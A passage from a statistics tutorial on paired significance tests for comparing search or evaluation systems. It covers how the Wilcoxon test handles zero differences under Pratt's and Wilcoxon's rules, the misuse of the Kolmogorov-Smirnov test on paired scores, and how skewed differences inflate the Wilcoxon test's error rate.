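The same 36 averages give a confidence interval. A test at the 5% level rejects when W− or W+ is 3 or less, so the interval runs from the fourth-smallest average to the fourth-largest, which is −0.01 to 0.17. Its exact coverage is 96.1% if the differences are symmetric about their centre. The interval just includes zero, which agrees with the p-value of 0.055.

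R returns the estimate and the interval when the call includes *conf.int = TRUE*. When R uses the normal approximation for the p-value, it also uses that approximation for the estimate, which may then differ slightly from the median of the averages. In *Base R wilcox.test gives incorrect answers, has been fixed in DescTools*, Philips urged the developers to adopt a fast algorithm by Monahan instead.

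### Queries on which the systems tie

It is not obvious how the Wilcoxon test should treat a difference of zero, which is neither a win nor a loss. Zeros are common in practice. For example, two search engines may both put the right answer first, or both fail to find it.

Wilcoxon's rule drops the zeros before ranking. In 1959, John Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences and then leaving their ranks out of both sums. The ten differences below show how much the choice can matter.

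| d | Rank by Wilcoxon's rule | Rank by Pratt's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dropped | dropped after ranking |
| 0 | dropped | dropped after ranking |
| −0.02 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.03 | 2 | 4 |
| +0.05 | 3 | 5 |
| +0.08 | 4 | 6 |
| +0.10 | 5 | 7 |
| +0.12 | 6 | 8 |
| +0.15 | 7 | 9 |
| +0.20 | 8 | 10 |

Under Wilcoxon's rule, W− is 3 and the two-sided p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. Under Pratt's rule, W− is 7. Seven of the 256 sign patterns have a W− of 7 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 14/256, or 0.055. The result is significant at the 0.05 level only under Wilcoxon's rule.

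Pratt's rule adds the number of zeros to the rank of each nonzero difference, which makes the ranks proportionally closer. The largest rank is eight times the smallest under Wilcoxon's rule but only 3.3 times the smallest under Pratt's. As the number of zeros grows, Pratt's version approaches the sign test. Pratt's rule raises the p-value here because B's two losses are small and their size counts for less.

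SciPy's documentation describes Pratt's rule as more conservative, but the rule can give the smaller p-value. Suppose B ties on two queries, wins seven by different amounts and loses one by more than any of its wins. Wilcoxon's rule gives a p-value of 0.195 and Pratt's gives 0.117.

This second example also shows Pratt's main objection to dropping zeros. If the two ties became losses for B of 0.001 and 0.002, smaller than any of the wins, the evidence for B should weaken. But under Wilcoxon's rule, the two new losses join the ranking and the p-value falls from 0.195 to 0.160. Under Pratt's rule, it rises from 0.117 to 0.160.

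Geyer (2026), in *Fuzzy Rank Tests and Confidence Intervals*, goes further and calls dropping zeros "cherry-picking" because it suppresses data that favour the null hypothesis. Geyer notes that even the standard textbook by Hollander, Wolfe and Chicken recommends it only when zeros are a very small percentage of the data. Geyer's alternative treats a zero as a real difference that the measurement was too coarse to detect, and reports a range of p-values instead of one. That assumption fits rounded lengths or weights better than it fits a tie between two search engines that both put the right answer first.

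Dropping zeros can be justified in a test of symmetry, although Geyer claims it never can. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so under the null hypothesis the signs of the other differences are still independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. With exact p-values, dropping zeros and Pratt's rule both keep the Type I error rate at or below α, and neither always has more power. Pratt's rule is still the better default because small changes in the scores cannot move its result in the wrong direction. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing the scores and report how many queries tied.

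The number of ties matters because ties don't count as evidence of a small difference under either rule. If two systems tie on 992 of 1,000 queries and B wins the other eight, the exact p-value is 2/256, or 0.008, under both rules. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate over all 1,000 queries is zero, since both differences are zero in most pairs.

Software defaults for handling zero differences have recently diverged. According to R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests* (2026), exact p-values follow Pratt's rule from R 4.6.0 onwards, and the normal approximation will do so from R 4.7.0. Hyde's *What's New in R 4.6.0?* (2026) gives 24 April 2026 as that version's planned release date. In *feature and bug in wilcox.test*, Scholz had asked for Pratt's rule as an option, noting that Lehmann preferred it in his textbook. JMP, a commercial statistics package, also uses Pratt's method to adjust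 for zeros. Urbano's remark that software still drops zeros by default therefore applies to SciPy but not to all packages.

| Software | Default treatment of zeros | Default p-value |
|---|---|---|
| R 4.6, fewer than 50 queries | Pratt | Exact, even with ties |
| R 4.6, 50 or more queries | Wilcoxon | Normal approximation |
| SciPy 1.18 | Wilcoxon | Exact up to 50 queries, or up to 13 if there are ties or zeros; otherwise normal approximation |
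| JMP | Pratt | Exact up to 20 queries, then an approximation based on Student's t |

In R 4.6, adding a fiftieth query can therefore change the p-value partly because R then treats zeros differently. SciPy offers Pratt's rule through *zero_method="pratt"*. Its third option, "zsplit", splits the zeros' ranks equally between the positive and negative rank sums.

### The scale of the scores

Applying the same increasing transformation to all the scores leaves the KS statistic unchanged. The Wilcoxon statistic can change, because the test ranks the differences between scores by size, and the transformation can alter that order.

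Reciprocal rank, for example, changes by 0.5 when the first relevant result moves from position 1 to position 2, but by only 0.03 when it moves from position 50 to position 20. The second move covers 30 times as many positions but changes reciprocal rank by only about a seventeenth as much.

This can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two systems answer 24 queries. On 12 of them, System A puts the first relevant result at the top, and System B puts it between 1 and 12 places lower. On the other 12, System A puts it between positions 50 and 100, and System B puts it at least 20 places higher, but never above position 20. No two differences are the same size on either scale.

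When the differences are measured in positions, every loss for B is smaller than every win. The losses take ranks 1 to 12, which add up to 78, and the wins take ranks 13 to 24, which add up to 222. The p-value is about 0.04 in favour of B. When they are measured in reciprocal rank, B loses at least 0.5 on each of the first 12 queries and gains at most 0.04 on each of the others, so the wins take ranks 1 to 12. The p-value is again about 0.04, but in favour of A.

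Both calculations are correct, but one gives more weight to pushing the right answer off the top spot, and the other to moving it up from the fifth page of results. Taking the logarithm of the position is a third option, and it counts a move from 50 to 20 the same as a move from 5 to 2. The analyst needs a scale on which larger differences matter more to users, and should choose it before running the test.

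Some textbooks obscure this requirement by recommending the Wilcoxon test for ordinal data, meaning scores for which only the order is meaningful. Of the 25 textbooks that Urbano reviewed, ten contain a table or decision tree for choosing a test, and five of those make this recommendation. But the test ranks differences by size, and with ordinal scores there is no way to tell whether a change from "poor" to "fair" is larger than one from "good" to "excellent". The sign test can be used with such scores because it needs only the direction of each difference.

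### Correct and incorrect answers

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, every non-zero difference is +1 or −1, so all of them tie in size. If exactly one system is right on m queries, Wilcoxon's rule gives each of those queries the average rank, (m+1)/2. W+ is then B's number of wins multiplied by (m+1)/2, so the exact Wilcoxon test is equivalent to the sign test, which for these scores is also the exact version of McNemar's test.

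Suppose two models answer 100 questions. B alone is right on 15, A alone is right on 5, and on the other 80 they are both right or both wrong. Under the null hypothesis, each of the 20 questions on which the models differ is equally likely to favor A or B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is 0.041. Pratt's rule gives the same probability, because it raises the ranks of all 20 questions by the same amount.

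SciPy's default gives 0.025 instead of this p-value, because with ties and more than 13 differences it uses the normal approximation without a continuity correction. The approximation is poor here because all 20 questions share the rank 10.5, so W+ can only change in steps of 10.5. For correct/incorrect scores, the exact McNemar test is simpler because it needs only the two counts, here 15 and 5.

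## What goes wrong when the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is applied to paired results

When both systems answer the same queries, an analyst can still draw the two cumulative curves and measure the largest gap between them, D. But the usual p-value is wrong, because it assumes the two lists of scores came from separate sets of queries. Sharing the queries normally makes chance gaps smaller. D can also stay tiny when one system wins every query, and no change to the p-value can fix that.

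### Chance gaps when the systems share queries

A query changes the gap between the two cumulative curves at a cut-off x only if one system scores at or below x and the other scores above it. If both score at or below x, the query raises both curves by 1/n at x, which leaves the gap unchanged. If both score above x, it raises neither curve there.

Suppose both systems have the same marginal distribution F, and let H(x, x) be the probability that both score at or below x on the same query. System A alone is at or below x with probability F(x) − H(x, x), and the same goes for System B alone. Each query therefore moves the gap up by 1/n, down by 1/n or not at all, with up and down equally likely, which gives

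Var[F_A(x) − F_B(x)] = 2[F(x) − H(x, x)] / n

If the scores are independent, H(x, x) equals F(x)² and the variance is 2F(x)[1 − F(x)]/n. The standard KS p-value assumes this variance. If the systems tend to do well and badly on the same queries, H(x, x) is larger than F(x)², so the true variance is smaller and the standard p-value is too large. The p-value is too small if one system tends to succeed where the other fails.

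A Gaussian copula shows how large the error can be. It models the two scores as correlated normal variables, each transformed to have whatever marginal distribution the analyst wants. Let F be the probability that one system's score is at or below the median, and H the probability that both systems' scores are. Then F is 1/2 and H is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the correlation of the normal variables. With ρ = 0.8, H is 0.398, so F − H is 0.102, compared with 0.25 under independence. The variance of the gap between the two empirical distribution functions at the median is therefore 41% of its value for independent samples.

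| Correlation | Variance of the gap at the median | Variance of the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 159% | 180% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 5% |

Both columns show values relative to independent samples, and the last column assumes normally distributed scores. Even with a correct p-value, pairing improves the precision of the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions less than it improves the precision of the average difference.

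No single correction factor works for every cut-off. With the same correlation of 0.8, the variance at the 5th percentile is 53% of its independent value, not 41%. Martínez-Camblor, Carleos and Corral (2014), in *Cramér-Von Mises Statistic for Repeated Measures*, give the covariance between the gaps at any two cut-offs. It is the covariance for independent samples minus a term that depends on how the two systems' scores are related, which varies between pairs of systems.

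The extra term can halve the covariance everywhere, for example when two systems return identical scores on a random half of the queries and unrelated scores on the other half. Differences that arise by chance between the two empirical distributions are then smaller by a factor of √2. In large samples, a KS test at α = 0.05 would reject a true null hypothesis in only about one experiment in 800, and a reported p-value of 0.315 should be 0.05.

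At the opposite extreme, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and B's score is always 1 minus A's. The two systems have the same score distribution, but every query that is easy for one is hard for the other. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's large-sample Type I error rate is then 11% instead of 5%. Real systems' scores are rarely this opposed, so the usual error is a p-value that is too large.

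### Ten wins and a p-value of 1

System B beats System A on all ten of the following queries, by between 0.045 and 0.09.

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| System B | 0.14 | 0.235 | 0.33 | 0.425 | 0.52 | 0.615 | 0.71 | 0.805 | 0.90 | 0.995 |

The twenty scores alternate between A and B when sorted by size, so the two curves are never more than one step apart. D is 0.1, the smallest value it can take with two lists of ten distinct scores, and the p-value is 1. The Wilcoxon test gives W+ = 55, the maximum, and a p-value of 2/1024, or about 0.002.

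With more queries of the same kind, the largest gap would settle at about 0.09, which would be significant under the standard KS test only with more than 400 queries. Six would have been enough for the Wilcoxon test. The KS test is close to useless for showing that B did better on every query, which someone choosing between these two systems would want to know.

### Equal averages and unequal risks

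The steady and erratic systems from the first section give the opposite result. Suppose System A scores close to 0.5 on all 20 queries, while System B scores close to 0 on ten of them and close to 1 on the other ten. No two scores are exactly equal. Just below A's lowest score, A's curve is still at 0 and B's has reached 0.5, so D is 0.5. The independent-sample formula gives a p-value of 0.012.

The per-query differences are about −0.5 on ten queries and +0.5 on the other ten. If wins and losses alternate when the differences are ranked by absolute size, W+ is 100 or 110, compared with an expected value of 105, and the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.87.

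The two tests measure different things, and both results are reasonable. If a user needs a score of at least 0.3, A succeeds on all 20 queries and B on ten. If the user needs at least 0.9, B succeeds on ten and A on none. A significant D shows that the choice of system may depend on the user's cut-off. If only the total score matters, as when each score measures minutes saved, the systems are equally good and the Wilcoxon result is the relevant one.

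### Two hundred correct or incorrect answers

Many evaluations only record whether each answer was right. Suppose two classifiers label the same 200 items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 6 |
| A wrong | 18 | 26 |

Classifier A is right on 78% of the items and classifier B on 84%, so the KS statistic D is 0.06. The standard KS test gives a p-value of about 0.86. The exact McNemar test, which uses only the 24 items on which exactly one classifier is right, gives 0.023.

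Some of this discrepancy comes from ties and some from pairing. The permutation test that Konstantinou and colleagues describe for independent samples removes only the effect of ties, which lowers the p-value to 0.16. It still treats the lists as unrelated, so it implies a variance of 0.31/n for the gap. The two systems fall on opposite sides of the cut-off between wrong and right on only 12% of the items, so the variance under the null hypothesis is 0.12/n. Accounting for the pairing lowers the p-value further, to 0.023.

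### Swapping scores within each query

*A randomly swapped bootstrap for paired data* (Wang, Amsler and Schmidt, *Empirical Economics*, 2025) proposes a way to keep D and correct its p-value. The method is the permutation test for paired results with D in place of the average difference. It repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen queries and counts how often the resulting D is at least as large as the original.

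Each swap keeps a query's two scores together, so the shuffled lists have the same dependence and the same ties as the real ones. The R package *ppks* has a function of the same name that runs the test on two lists of scores. According to the package manual, *Permutation Based Paired Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (Tsagris, 2025), the function makes 999 random swaps by default and returns only a p-value, so the analyst has to calculate D separately.

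Snow (2005) posted a few lines of code for the same idea before the paper appeared, in a reply on R's help list titled *permutational Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value for paired data*. Snow's test data have 100 pairs of normally distributed scores, with B ahead by 0.2 standard deviations on average and behind on only about 2% of pairs. The population gap is 0.08, well below the standard test's 5% limit of 0.19. But only about 8% of pairs straddle the median, so the gap there has a standard deviation of about 0.028 under random swaps, compared with 0.071 under the independent-sample formula. Swapping therefore makes this difference much easier to detect.

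Snow's code has one flaw that matters for evaluation scores. It counts only the swaps that give a larger D than the original, when it should also count those that give an equal D. D takes few distinct values, so ties are common. Leaving them out would lower the p-value for the 200 classified items from 0.023 to 0.007.

If pairs with equal results are included, randomly swapping the two results within each pair fully corrects the p-value for the classified items. Only the 24 items on which the classifiers differ can affect D, and each is equally likely to favour either classifier after a random swap, so the test becomes the exact McNemar test. In the steady-against-erratic example, swapping barely changes the p-value because A's scores are little help in predicting B's. If B's failures and successes alternate when the queries are sorted by A's score, swapping gives a p-value of 0.0117, compared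 with 0.0123 from the independent-sample formula.

For the ten wins, the p-value is still 1. The two scores for each query are next to each other in the sorted list, so swapping them only changes which curve steps up first, and D is exactly 0.1 for all 1,024 combinations of swaps. (Snow's code would report a p-value of 0 because it doesn't count results equal to the observed D.) Swapping uses the pairing to work out how large D can get by chance, but D itself is still calculated without using the pairing.

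That is only part of the explanation. Like D, the average difference can be calculated from two unpaired lists, yet the permutation test on it gives a p-value of 0.002 for the same ten queries. The average difference equals the area between the two curves, with parts where B's curve is higher counting as negative, so ten small gaps in the same direction add up. D is only the largest gap. At any cut-off, at most one of these ten queries has its two results on opposite sides, so D never reflects more than one win.

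### Tests of equal marginal distributions

Random swapping assumes exchangeability, but an analyst who uses D usually wants to test the weaker hypothesis that the two systems have equal marginal distributions, which economists call marginal homogeneity. *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data* (Bugni, Bunting and Ren, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Ditzhaus and Gaigall tested whether monthly returns on the Japanese and American stock markets have the same distribution. Each month corresponds to a query, and a test for independent samples would not be valid because world markets move together.

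Bugni and colleagues proved that, with two systems, swapping still gives the right Type I error rate in large samples when the marginal distributions are equal but the scores are not exchangeable. Their proof is for a Cramér-von Mises statistic, which adds up the squared gaps at a fixed set of cut-offs instead of taking the largest gap. Swapping works because it preserves the covariance between the gaps at any two cut-offs. That covariance depends on the product of each query's contributions to the two gaps. Swapping the query's scores reverses the sign of both contributions, so their product stays the same. With the rotated scores from the first section, the swapped data include wins and losses that could never occur, but the gaps still vary by the right amount.

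This argument fails for three or more systems, because shuffling their scores also mixes up the relationships between pairs of systems. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 50 observations per system, in which two systems always had identical scores and a third was independent of both. Their statistic adds up each system's squared distance from the combined curve. The third system should have contributed about four times as much as either of the others, but shuffling spread the contributions evenly. At a nominal 5% level, the permutation test rejected the true null hypothesis 8.8% of the time.

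Their alternative, a bootstrap, rejected it 5.4% of the time. The bootstrap draws whole queries at random with replacement, keeping all the systems' scores for each query together. Each new sample gives a new curve of gaps, and subtracting the original curve leaves only the variation due to chance. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019) also uses a bootstrap for a KS test of two dependent variables, because the distribution of D depends in a complicated way on how the data arose. The bootstrap doesn't make D better at detecting consistent small wins. For the ten queries above, it gives a p-value of 0.9996.

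A Cramér-von Mises statistic doesn't help with those ten wins either, because squaring the gaps removes their direction. It does help with differences in spread or shape. In simulations, Martínez-Camblor and colleagues found that it had clearly more power to detect these than the Friedman test, which ranks the systems within each query, and was competitive when one distribution was simply higher than another.

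Evaluation scores often take only a few values, and Bugni and colleagues suggest a convenient test for such data. The analyst measures the gap between the two systems' cumulative distribution curves at every possible score except the highest, where both curves must equal 1. Precision at 10 has ten such cut-offs. A standardized version of the statistic scales the gaps using their estimated variances and covariances. In large samples, it follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom if the marginal distributions are equal. The method fails if, at any cut-off, no query has one system's score above it and the other's at or below it, because the estimated variance of that gap is then zero.

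When answers are scored only as correct or incorrect, the two systems' score distributions can differ at only one cut-off. For the 200 classified items, the standardized statistic is 6.19, with a p-value of 0.013. The usual large-sample version of McNemar's test gives a statistic of 6.00 and a p-value of 0.014.

### Comparing wins with losses of the same size

The KS test can also be applied to the per-query differences, d. *Differentially Private Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Tests* (Awan and Wang, 2022) compares the distribution of d with that of −d. These distributions are identical if d is symmetric about zero, so the null hypothesis is the same as for the Wilcoxon test, not equality of the marginal distributions.

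The largest gap between these two curves is simple to calculate by hand. Sort the differences from largest to smallest, ignoring their signs, and keep a running total that goes up by 1 for each win and down by 1 for each loss. The statistic is the furthest this total gets from zero, divided by the number of queries. (Differences of equal size go into the total together, and zeros leave it unchanged.)

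For the eight queries used to explain the Wilcoxon test, the five largest differences are all wins for B. The running total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, so the statistic is 5/8. Under the null hypothesis, each step is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The total reaches 5 or −5 in 36 of the 256 possible sequences, which gives a p-value of 0.141, between the Wilcoxon test's 0.055 and the sign test's 0.289. The sign test uses only the final total, while the symmetry test also uses the order of the wins and losses. In large samples without ties, the result is significant at 5% when the statistic is at least 2.24/√n.

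Applying all four tests to the three examples gives these p-values:

| Test | Ten small wins | Steady against erratic | 200 classified items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KS | 1 | 0.012 | 0.86 |
| KS with swaps within queries | 1 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| KS-type symmetry test | 0.002 | 1 | 0.023 |
| Wilcoxon | 0.002 | 0.87 | 0.023 |

The symmetry test agrees with the Wilcoxon test about the ten wins because both use the differences. Like the Wilcoxon test, it cannot detect a change in spread that leaves the differences symmetric. Awan and Wang give the example of two systems whose scores are normally distributed with equal means, but one has twice the variance of the other. All the paired tests they consider reject no more often than they would under the null hypothesis. The *ppks* manual demonstrates the swap test on similar data, where B's scores are A's plus random noise. The swap test can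 detect this difference in principle, but the population gap is only 0.08, and the manual's 30 pairs are far too few to detect it reliably.

The symmetry test detects some patterns that the Wilcoxon test cannot. When differences of +0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and +0.8 are equally common, W+ has the same average as it would under symmetry. In the symmetry test's running total, however, the wins of 0.8 come before any losses and raise the statistic to about 0.25, which is significant with about 80 queries. As with the Wilcoxon test, rejection does not establish which system has the higher average. The symmetry test will also reject for the rotated scores in a large enough sample, even though the two marginal distributions are identical.

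Awan and Wang compared the power of the sign, Wilcoxon and KS-type symmetry tests in simulations with 50 to 1,600 pairs. They added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data, and different statistics need different amounts of it. The Wilcoxon test was the most powerful when the differences were normally distributed and there was little noise. The KS-type test did better than the Wilcoxon test when there was more noise, when extreme differences were common, or when the differences were skewed with a median of zero. An ordinary evaluation adds no such noise, so these results are weak evidence of which test would have more power there.

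## Whether the Wilcoxon test can be trusted on real scores

Suppose System B beats System A by about 0.01 on 90 queries and loses by about 0.09 on the other 10. The gains and losses both total 0.9, so the two systems have the same average score. But every loss is larger than every win, so the wins take ranks 1 to 90 and W+ is 4,095. If the differences were symmetric about zero, W+ would average 2,525 with a standard deviation of 291. The observed W+ is 5.4 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value below one in ten million.

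This is a serious error if the analyst wants to know which system has the higher average score. If each of B's losses were 0.10 instead of 0.09, A would be ahead on average, but the Wilcoxon test would still favour B just as strongly. The result is correct if the analyst wants to know which system usually wins, because B does better on nine queries out of ten. The sign test addresses that question more directly and does not assume symmetry. Retrieval papers mostly compare average scores, so for them the result would usually be an error.

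Collecting more queries makes it worse. W+ counts the pairs of differences with a positive sum, so let θ be the probability that two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum. With n queries, the average value of z is about

(θ − 1/2) × √(3n)

If the differences are symmetric around zero, θ is 1/2 and z stays around zero however large n is. In the example, two differences have a positive sum only if both are wins, so θ is 0.9², or 0.81. The formula then gives a z of 5.4 for 100 queries and 12 for 500.

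### The paired t-test

The paired t-test asks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be chance. For the eight queries used earlier to explain the Wilcoxon test, the differences were +0.14, −0.02, +0.21, +0.05, −0.07, +0.09, +0.17 and +0.11. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the differences, which gives 0.085.
2. Find their standard deviation, dividing the sum of squares by n − 1. This gives 0.0947.
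3. Divide by √n to get the standard error, 0.0335.
4. Divide the average by the standard error. This gives t = 2.54, and Student's t distribution with n − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom turns it into a two-sided p-value of 0.039.

Student's distribution has heavier tails than the normal curve because the standard error is itself an estimate. The two distributions are almost the same for large n. The same numbers give a 95% confidence interval for the average difference of 0.085 ± 2.365 × 0.0335, or 0.006 to 0.164.

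The test assumes that the queries are independent draws and that the average difference is approximately normal. The p-value is exact if the individual differences are normal. If they are not, the average of many independent differences is still close to normal by the central limit theorem.

The number of queries needed depends mainly on skewness, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and moves further from zero as one tail gets longer than the other. The skewness of the average of n differences is the skewness of the individual differences divided by √n. With 50 queries, differences with a skewness of 1 therefore have an average with a skewness of about 0.14.

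Strong skewness can still make the t-test unreliable. Suppose the 90/10 split describes a whole population, which then has a skewness of −2.7, and an analyst draws 50 queries from it. The sample should contain about five heavy losses for B, but 11% of samples contain two or fewer. In those samples B appears to be ahead, and the standard error is too small because the heavy losses account for most of the spread, so the t-test gives a false positive for B. A few other samples contain far too many heavy losses, which brings the Type I error rate to about 12%. With 500 queries it falls to about 6%.

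The Wilcoxon test rejects in about 98% of samples of 50 from the same population.

### The permutation test on the average difference

The permutation test uses the same average but computes its p-value by flipping the signs of the differences, as in the first section. The p-value is the share of the 2ⁿ sign patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the eight queries above, the p-value is 0.055, compared with 0.039 for the t-test.

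Listing every sign pattern is practical for up to about 20 queries. With more queries, software draws patterns at random and includes the observed pattern in the count. With T random patterns, the standard error of the p-value is √(p(1 − p)/T). At a p-value of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.002 for 10,000 patterns and 0.0007 for 100,000.

In principle, this test needs symmetry as much as the Wilcoxon test does, since both flip signs at random. They behave differently on skewed data because this test uses the average difference and the Wilcoxon test uses W+. Random flips centre the average difference on zero and W+ on half the total of the ranks. If two systems have equal means, the average difference without flips is also centred on zero, even if the differences are skewed, but W+ without flips is centred on half the total only when θ is 1/2.

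Random flips also give the average difference about the right spread in large samples. Its standard deviation under the flips is √(Σd²)/n, which is close to its true standard error when the mean is zero. The permutation test and the t-test therefore give almost the same p-value when there are many queries. Both are less reliable when there are few. In samples of 50 from the 90/10 population, for example, the permutation test rejects about 11% of the time.

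*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares how well coding models edit large files, repeats each permutation test with the Wilcoxon test and treats a conclusion that holds under both as more credible. This is a reasonable way to check whether a few large differences drive the result, but a poor way to check for symmetry, because both tests assume it.

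### How skewed real differences are

The 90/10 population is an extreme case, so the test's reliability in practice depends on how far real differences are from symmetric. Urbano collected 1,209 runs (a run is one system's results on a set of queries) from TREC tasks held between 2011 and 2021, covering web search, microblogs, passage ranking and medical literature. Urbano paired the systems within each year's task, which gave 53,703 pairs, and calculated the skewness of each pair's differences at 50 queries for average precision, nDCG, precision at 10 and reciprocal rank.

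The absolute skewness was above about 0.5 for half of the pairs and above about 1 for a quarter of them. Some of this is chance, since half of all samples of 50 normally distributed differences would have an absolute skewness above 0.2. Samples from a symmetric distribution with heavy tails would have larger values, but the observed values were well above those too.

Urbano then simulated differences with a true mean of zero and varying skewness. He drew them from two adjustable families of distributions and set the standard deviation to 0.22, the median in the TREC data. For each setting, he drew 100,000 samples and counted how often each test rejected at α = 0.05.

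| Skewness | TREC pairs at least this skewed | t-test, 5 queries | t-test, 50 | t-test, 500 | Wilcoxon, 50 | Wilcoxon, 500 | Wilcoxon, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 14.1% | 75.7% | 100% |
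| 3 | 1% | 13.6% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 18.9% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 49.3% | 100% | 100% |

All of these rejections are wrong as conclusions about the mean. With a skewness of 1, the Wilcoxon test's error rate rises from 9.2% at 50 queries to 45.2% at 500, while the t-test's falls from 5.4% to 5.1%. Little asymmetry is needed for this, since by the formula for z, a θ just under 0.55 would produce roughly the Wilcoxon rates in that row.

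The t-test also has problems in the first column. With five queries, its error rate reaches 13.6% at a skewness of 3 and 18.9% at a skewness of 5, and with 50 queries the highest rate is still almost 10%. The Wilcoxon test makes no errors with five queries only because it cannot reject at 0.05 with so few.

Urbano also varied how heavy the tails were and the number of distinct scores. With 50 or more queries, neither made much difference to either test. Skewness is therefore the main thing to check, and a histogram of the differences is a good first step.

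Urbano calls the Wilcoxon test's failure catastrophic. That is fair for 500 queries or more, but less so for the 50 queries of a typical TREC task, where the error rate at the median skewness is 6.1%. The table may also overstate how skewed the differences are between systems that are equal on average. Most of the 53,703 pairs probably have unequal means, and when one system is ahead because of large gains on a few queries, those gains skew the differences.

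Ihemelandu and Ekstrand found the same trend with a different method. They fitted models to real scores from three recommendation data sets and MS MARCO, a passage-ranking data set with 6,980 queries, then used the models to simulate experiments with 25 to 20,000 queries. When the systems had equal means, the Wilcoxon test's error rate was close to the nominal rate in small samples and above it in large ones. The t-test and the permutation test had error rates close to nominal at every sample size.

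### Why analysts choose it for skewed data

Many analysts use the Wilcoxon test because their scores are not normally distributed. Urbano's review of 25 statistics textbooks helps explain why. It covers 11 general books, six on nonparametric methods and eight for particular fields, such as psychology and engineering. Eighteen describe nonparametric tests as making no assumptions or, more often, no assumptions about the form of the distribution, and nine call them "distribution-free". Roughly half of the books don't mention that the Wilcoxon test assumes symmetry.

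The books set stricter conditions for the t-test. Five say that the scores themselves must be normal, although the test is calculated from the differences. Only two say that the assumption applies to the average, and only ten discuss what happens in large samples. A reader could easily conclude that bounded scores such as precision rule out the t-test and that the Wilcoxon test is safe for any data.

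Recent papers use much the same reasoning. For example, *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) compares methods on 200 papers and prefers the Wilcoxon test because recall on individual papers is not normally distributed. But with 200 papers, the t-test is accurate unless the differences are very skewed. If their skewness were 1, the Wilcoxon test's error rate would be about 20%, by the same formula. The study also prefers the Wilcoxon test because ranks stop a few papers with very large differences from deciding the result. This is true, but if the claim is about average recall, those papers should count in full.

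*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) goes further and suggests the Wilcoxon test for data that may not be "even symmetric", although symmetry is the test's main assumption. The choice did little harm there, since the two tests gave the same ranges of model ranks in all but one analysis.

In *CoWriter* (2026), 14 people used both a new writing tool and a baseline. The study used paired t-tests for most measures but switched to the Wilcoxon test for one with a skewness of 2.28. With so few people and so much skewness, neither test is reliable, and a permutation test would not have solved the problem.

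*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, states that the Wilcoxon test assumes the differences are symmetric. It recommends the sign test when symmetry is doubtful and the claim is about the median difference. It also gives the strongest argument for the Wilcoxon test, which is its efficiency. When the differences are normal, the Wilcoxon test needs only about 5% more queries than the t-test for the same power, and when they are symmetric with heavy tails, it can need fewer than the t-test.

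### Two ways to simulate "no difference"

Retrieval researchers have argued about the Wilcoxon test for decades. In 2007, Smucker and colleagues compared the p-values from several tests on 18,820 pairs of TREC systems. After they removed the pairs that were overwhelmingly significant under every test, the typical (root-mean-square) difference from the permutation test's p-value was 0.007 for the t-test and 0.153 for the Wilcoxon test. They recommended that researchers stop using the Wilcoxon test, mainly because, they argued, a test should use the same statistic that researchers report.

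Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019), in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, objected that a test can disagree with the permutation test without being wrong. The permutation test makes errors too, and nobody knows which real systems are truly equal. Simulation avoids this problem because the researcher decides whether the systems differ.

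For each system and query, they fitted one distribution to the retrieval scores of relevant documents and another to those of irrelevant documents. To simulate two systems that did not differ, they drew two rankings from the same fitted model on each query and calculated the average precision of both. The Wilcoxon test and the permutation test rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time, and the t-test rejected it less often. In *Testing the tests*, Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021) instead simulated rankings with a curve relating a document's position to its chance of being relevant. They concluded that the Wilcoxon test was the most reliable.

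Urbano and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, from more than 500 million simulated p-values. They modelled each system's marginal distribution and used a copula to describe how the two systems' scores depend on each other. To simulate no difference, they gave both systems the same marginal distribution and drew new queries. The t-test and the permutation test had error rates of 5%. The Wilcoxon test's error rate was above 5% and rose with the number of queries.

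The two groups simulated different kinds of "no difference". Parapar and colleagues generated both rankings from the same model, which makes the systems exchangeable and the score differences symmetric. Urbano (2026) points out that this fully satisfies the Wilcoxon test's assumption. The test is then guaranteed to have the correct error rate, apart from the effects of ties, so these simulations don't show how it behaves without symmetry.

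Equal marginal distributions are a weaker condition, which allows skewed differences like those between the rotated scores in the first section. Such differences can arise in the 2019 simulations but not in those of Parapar and colleagues.

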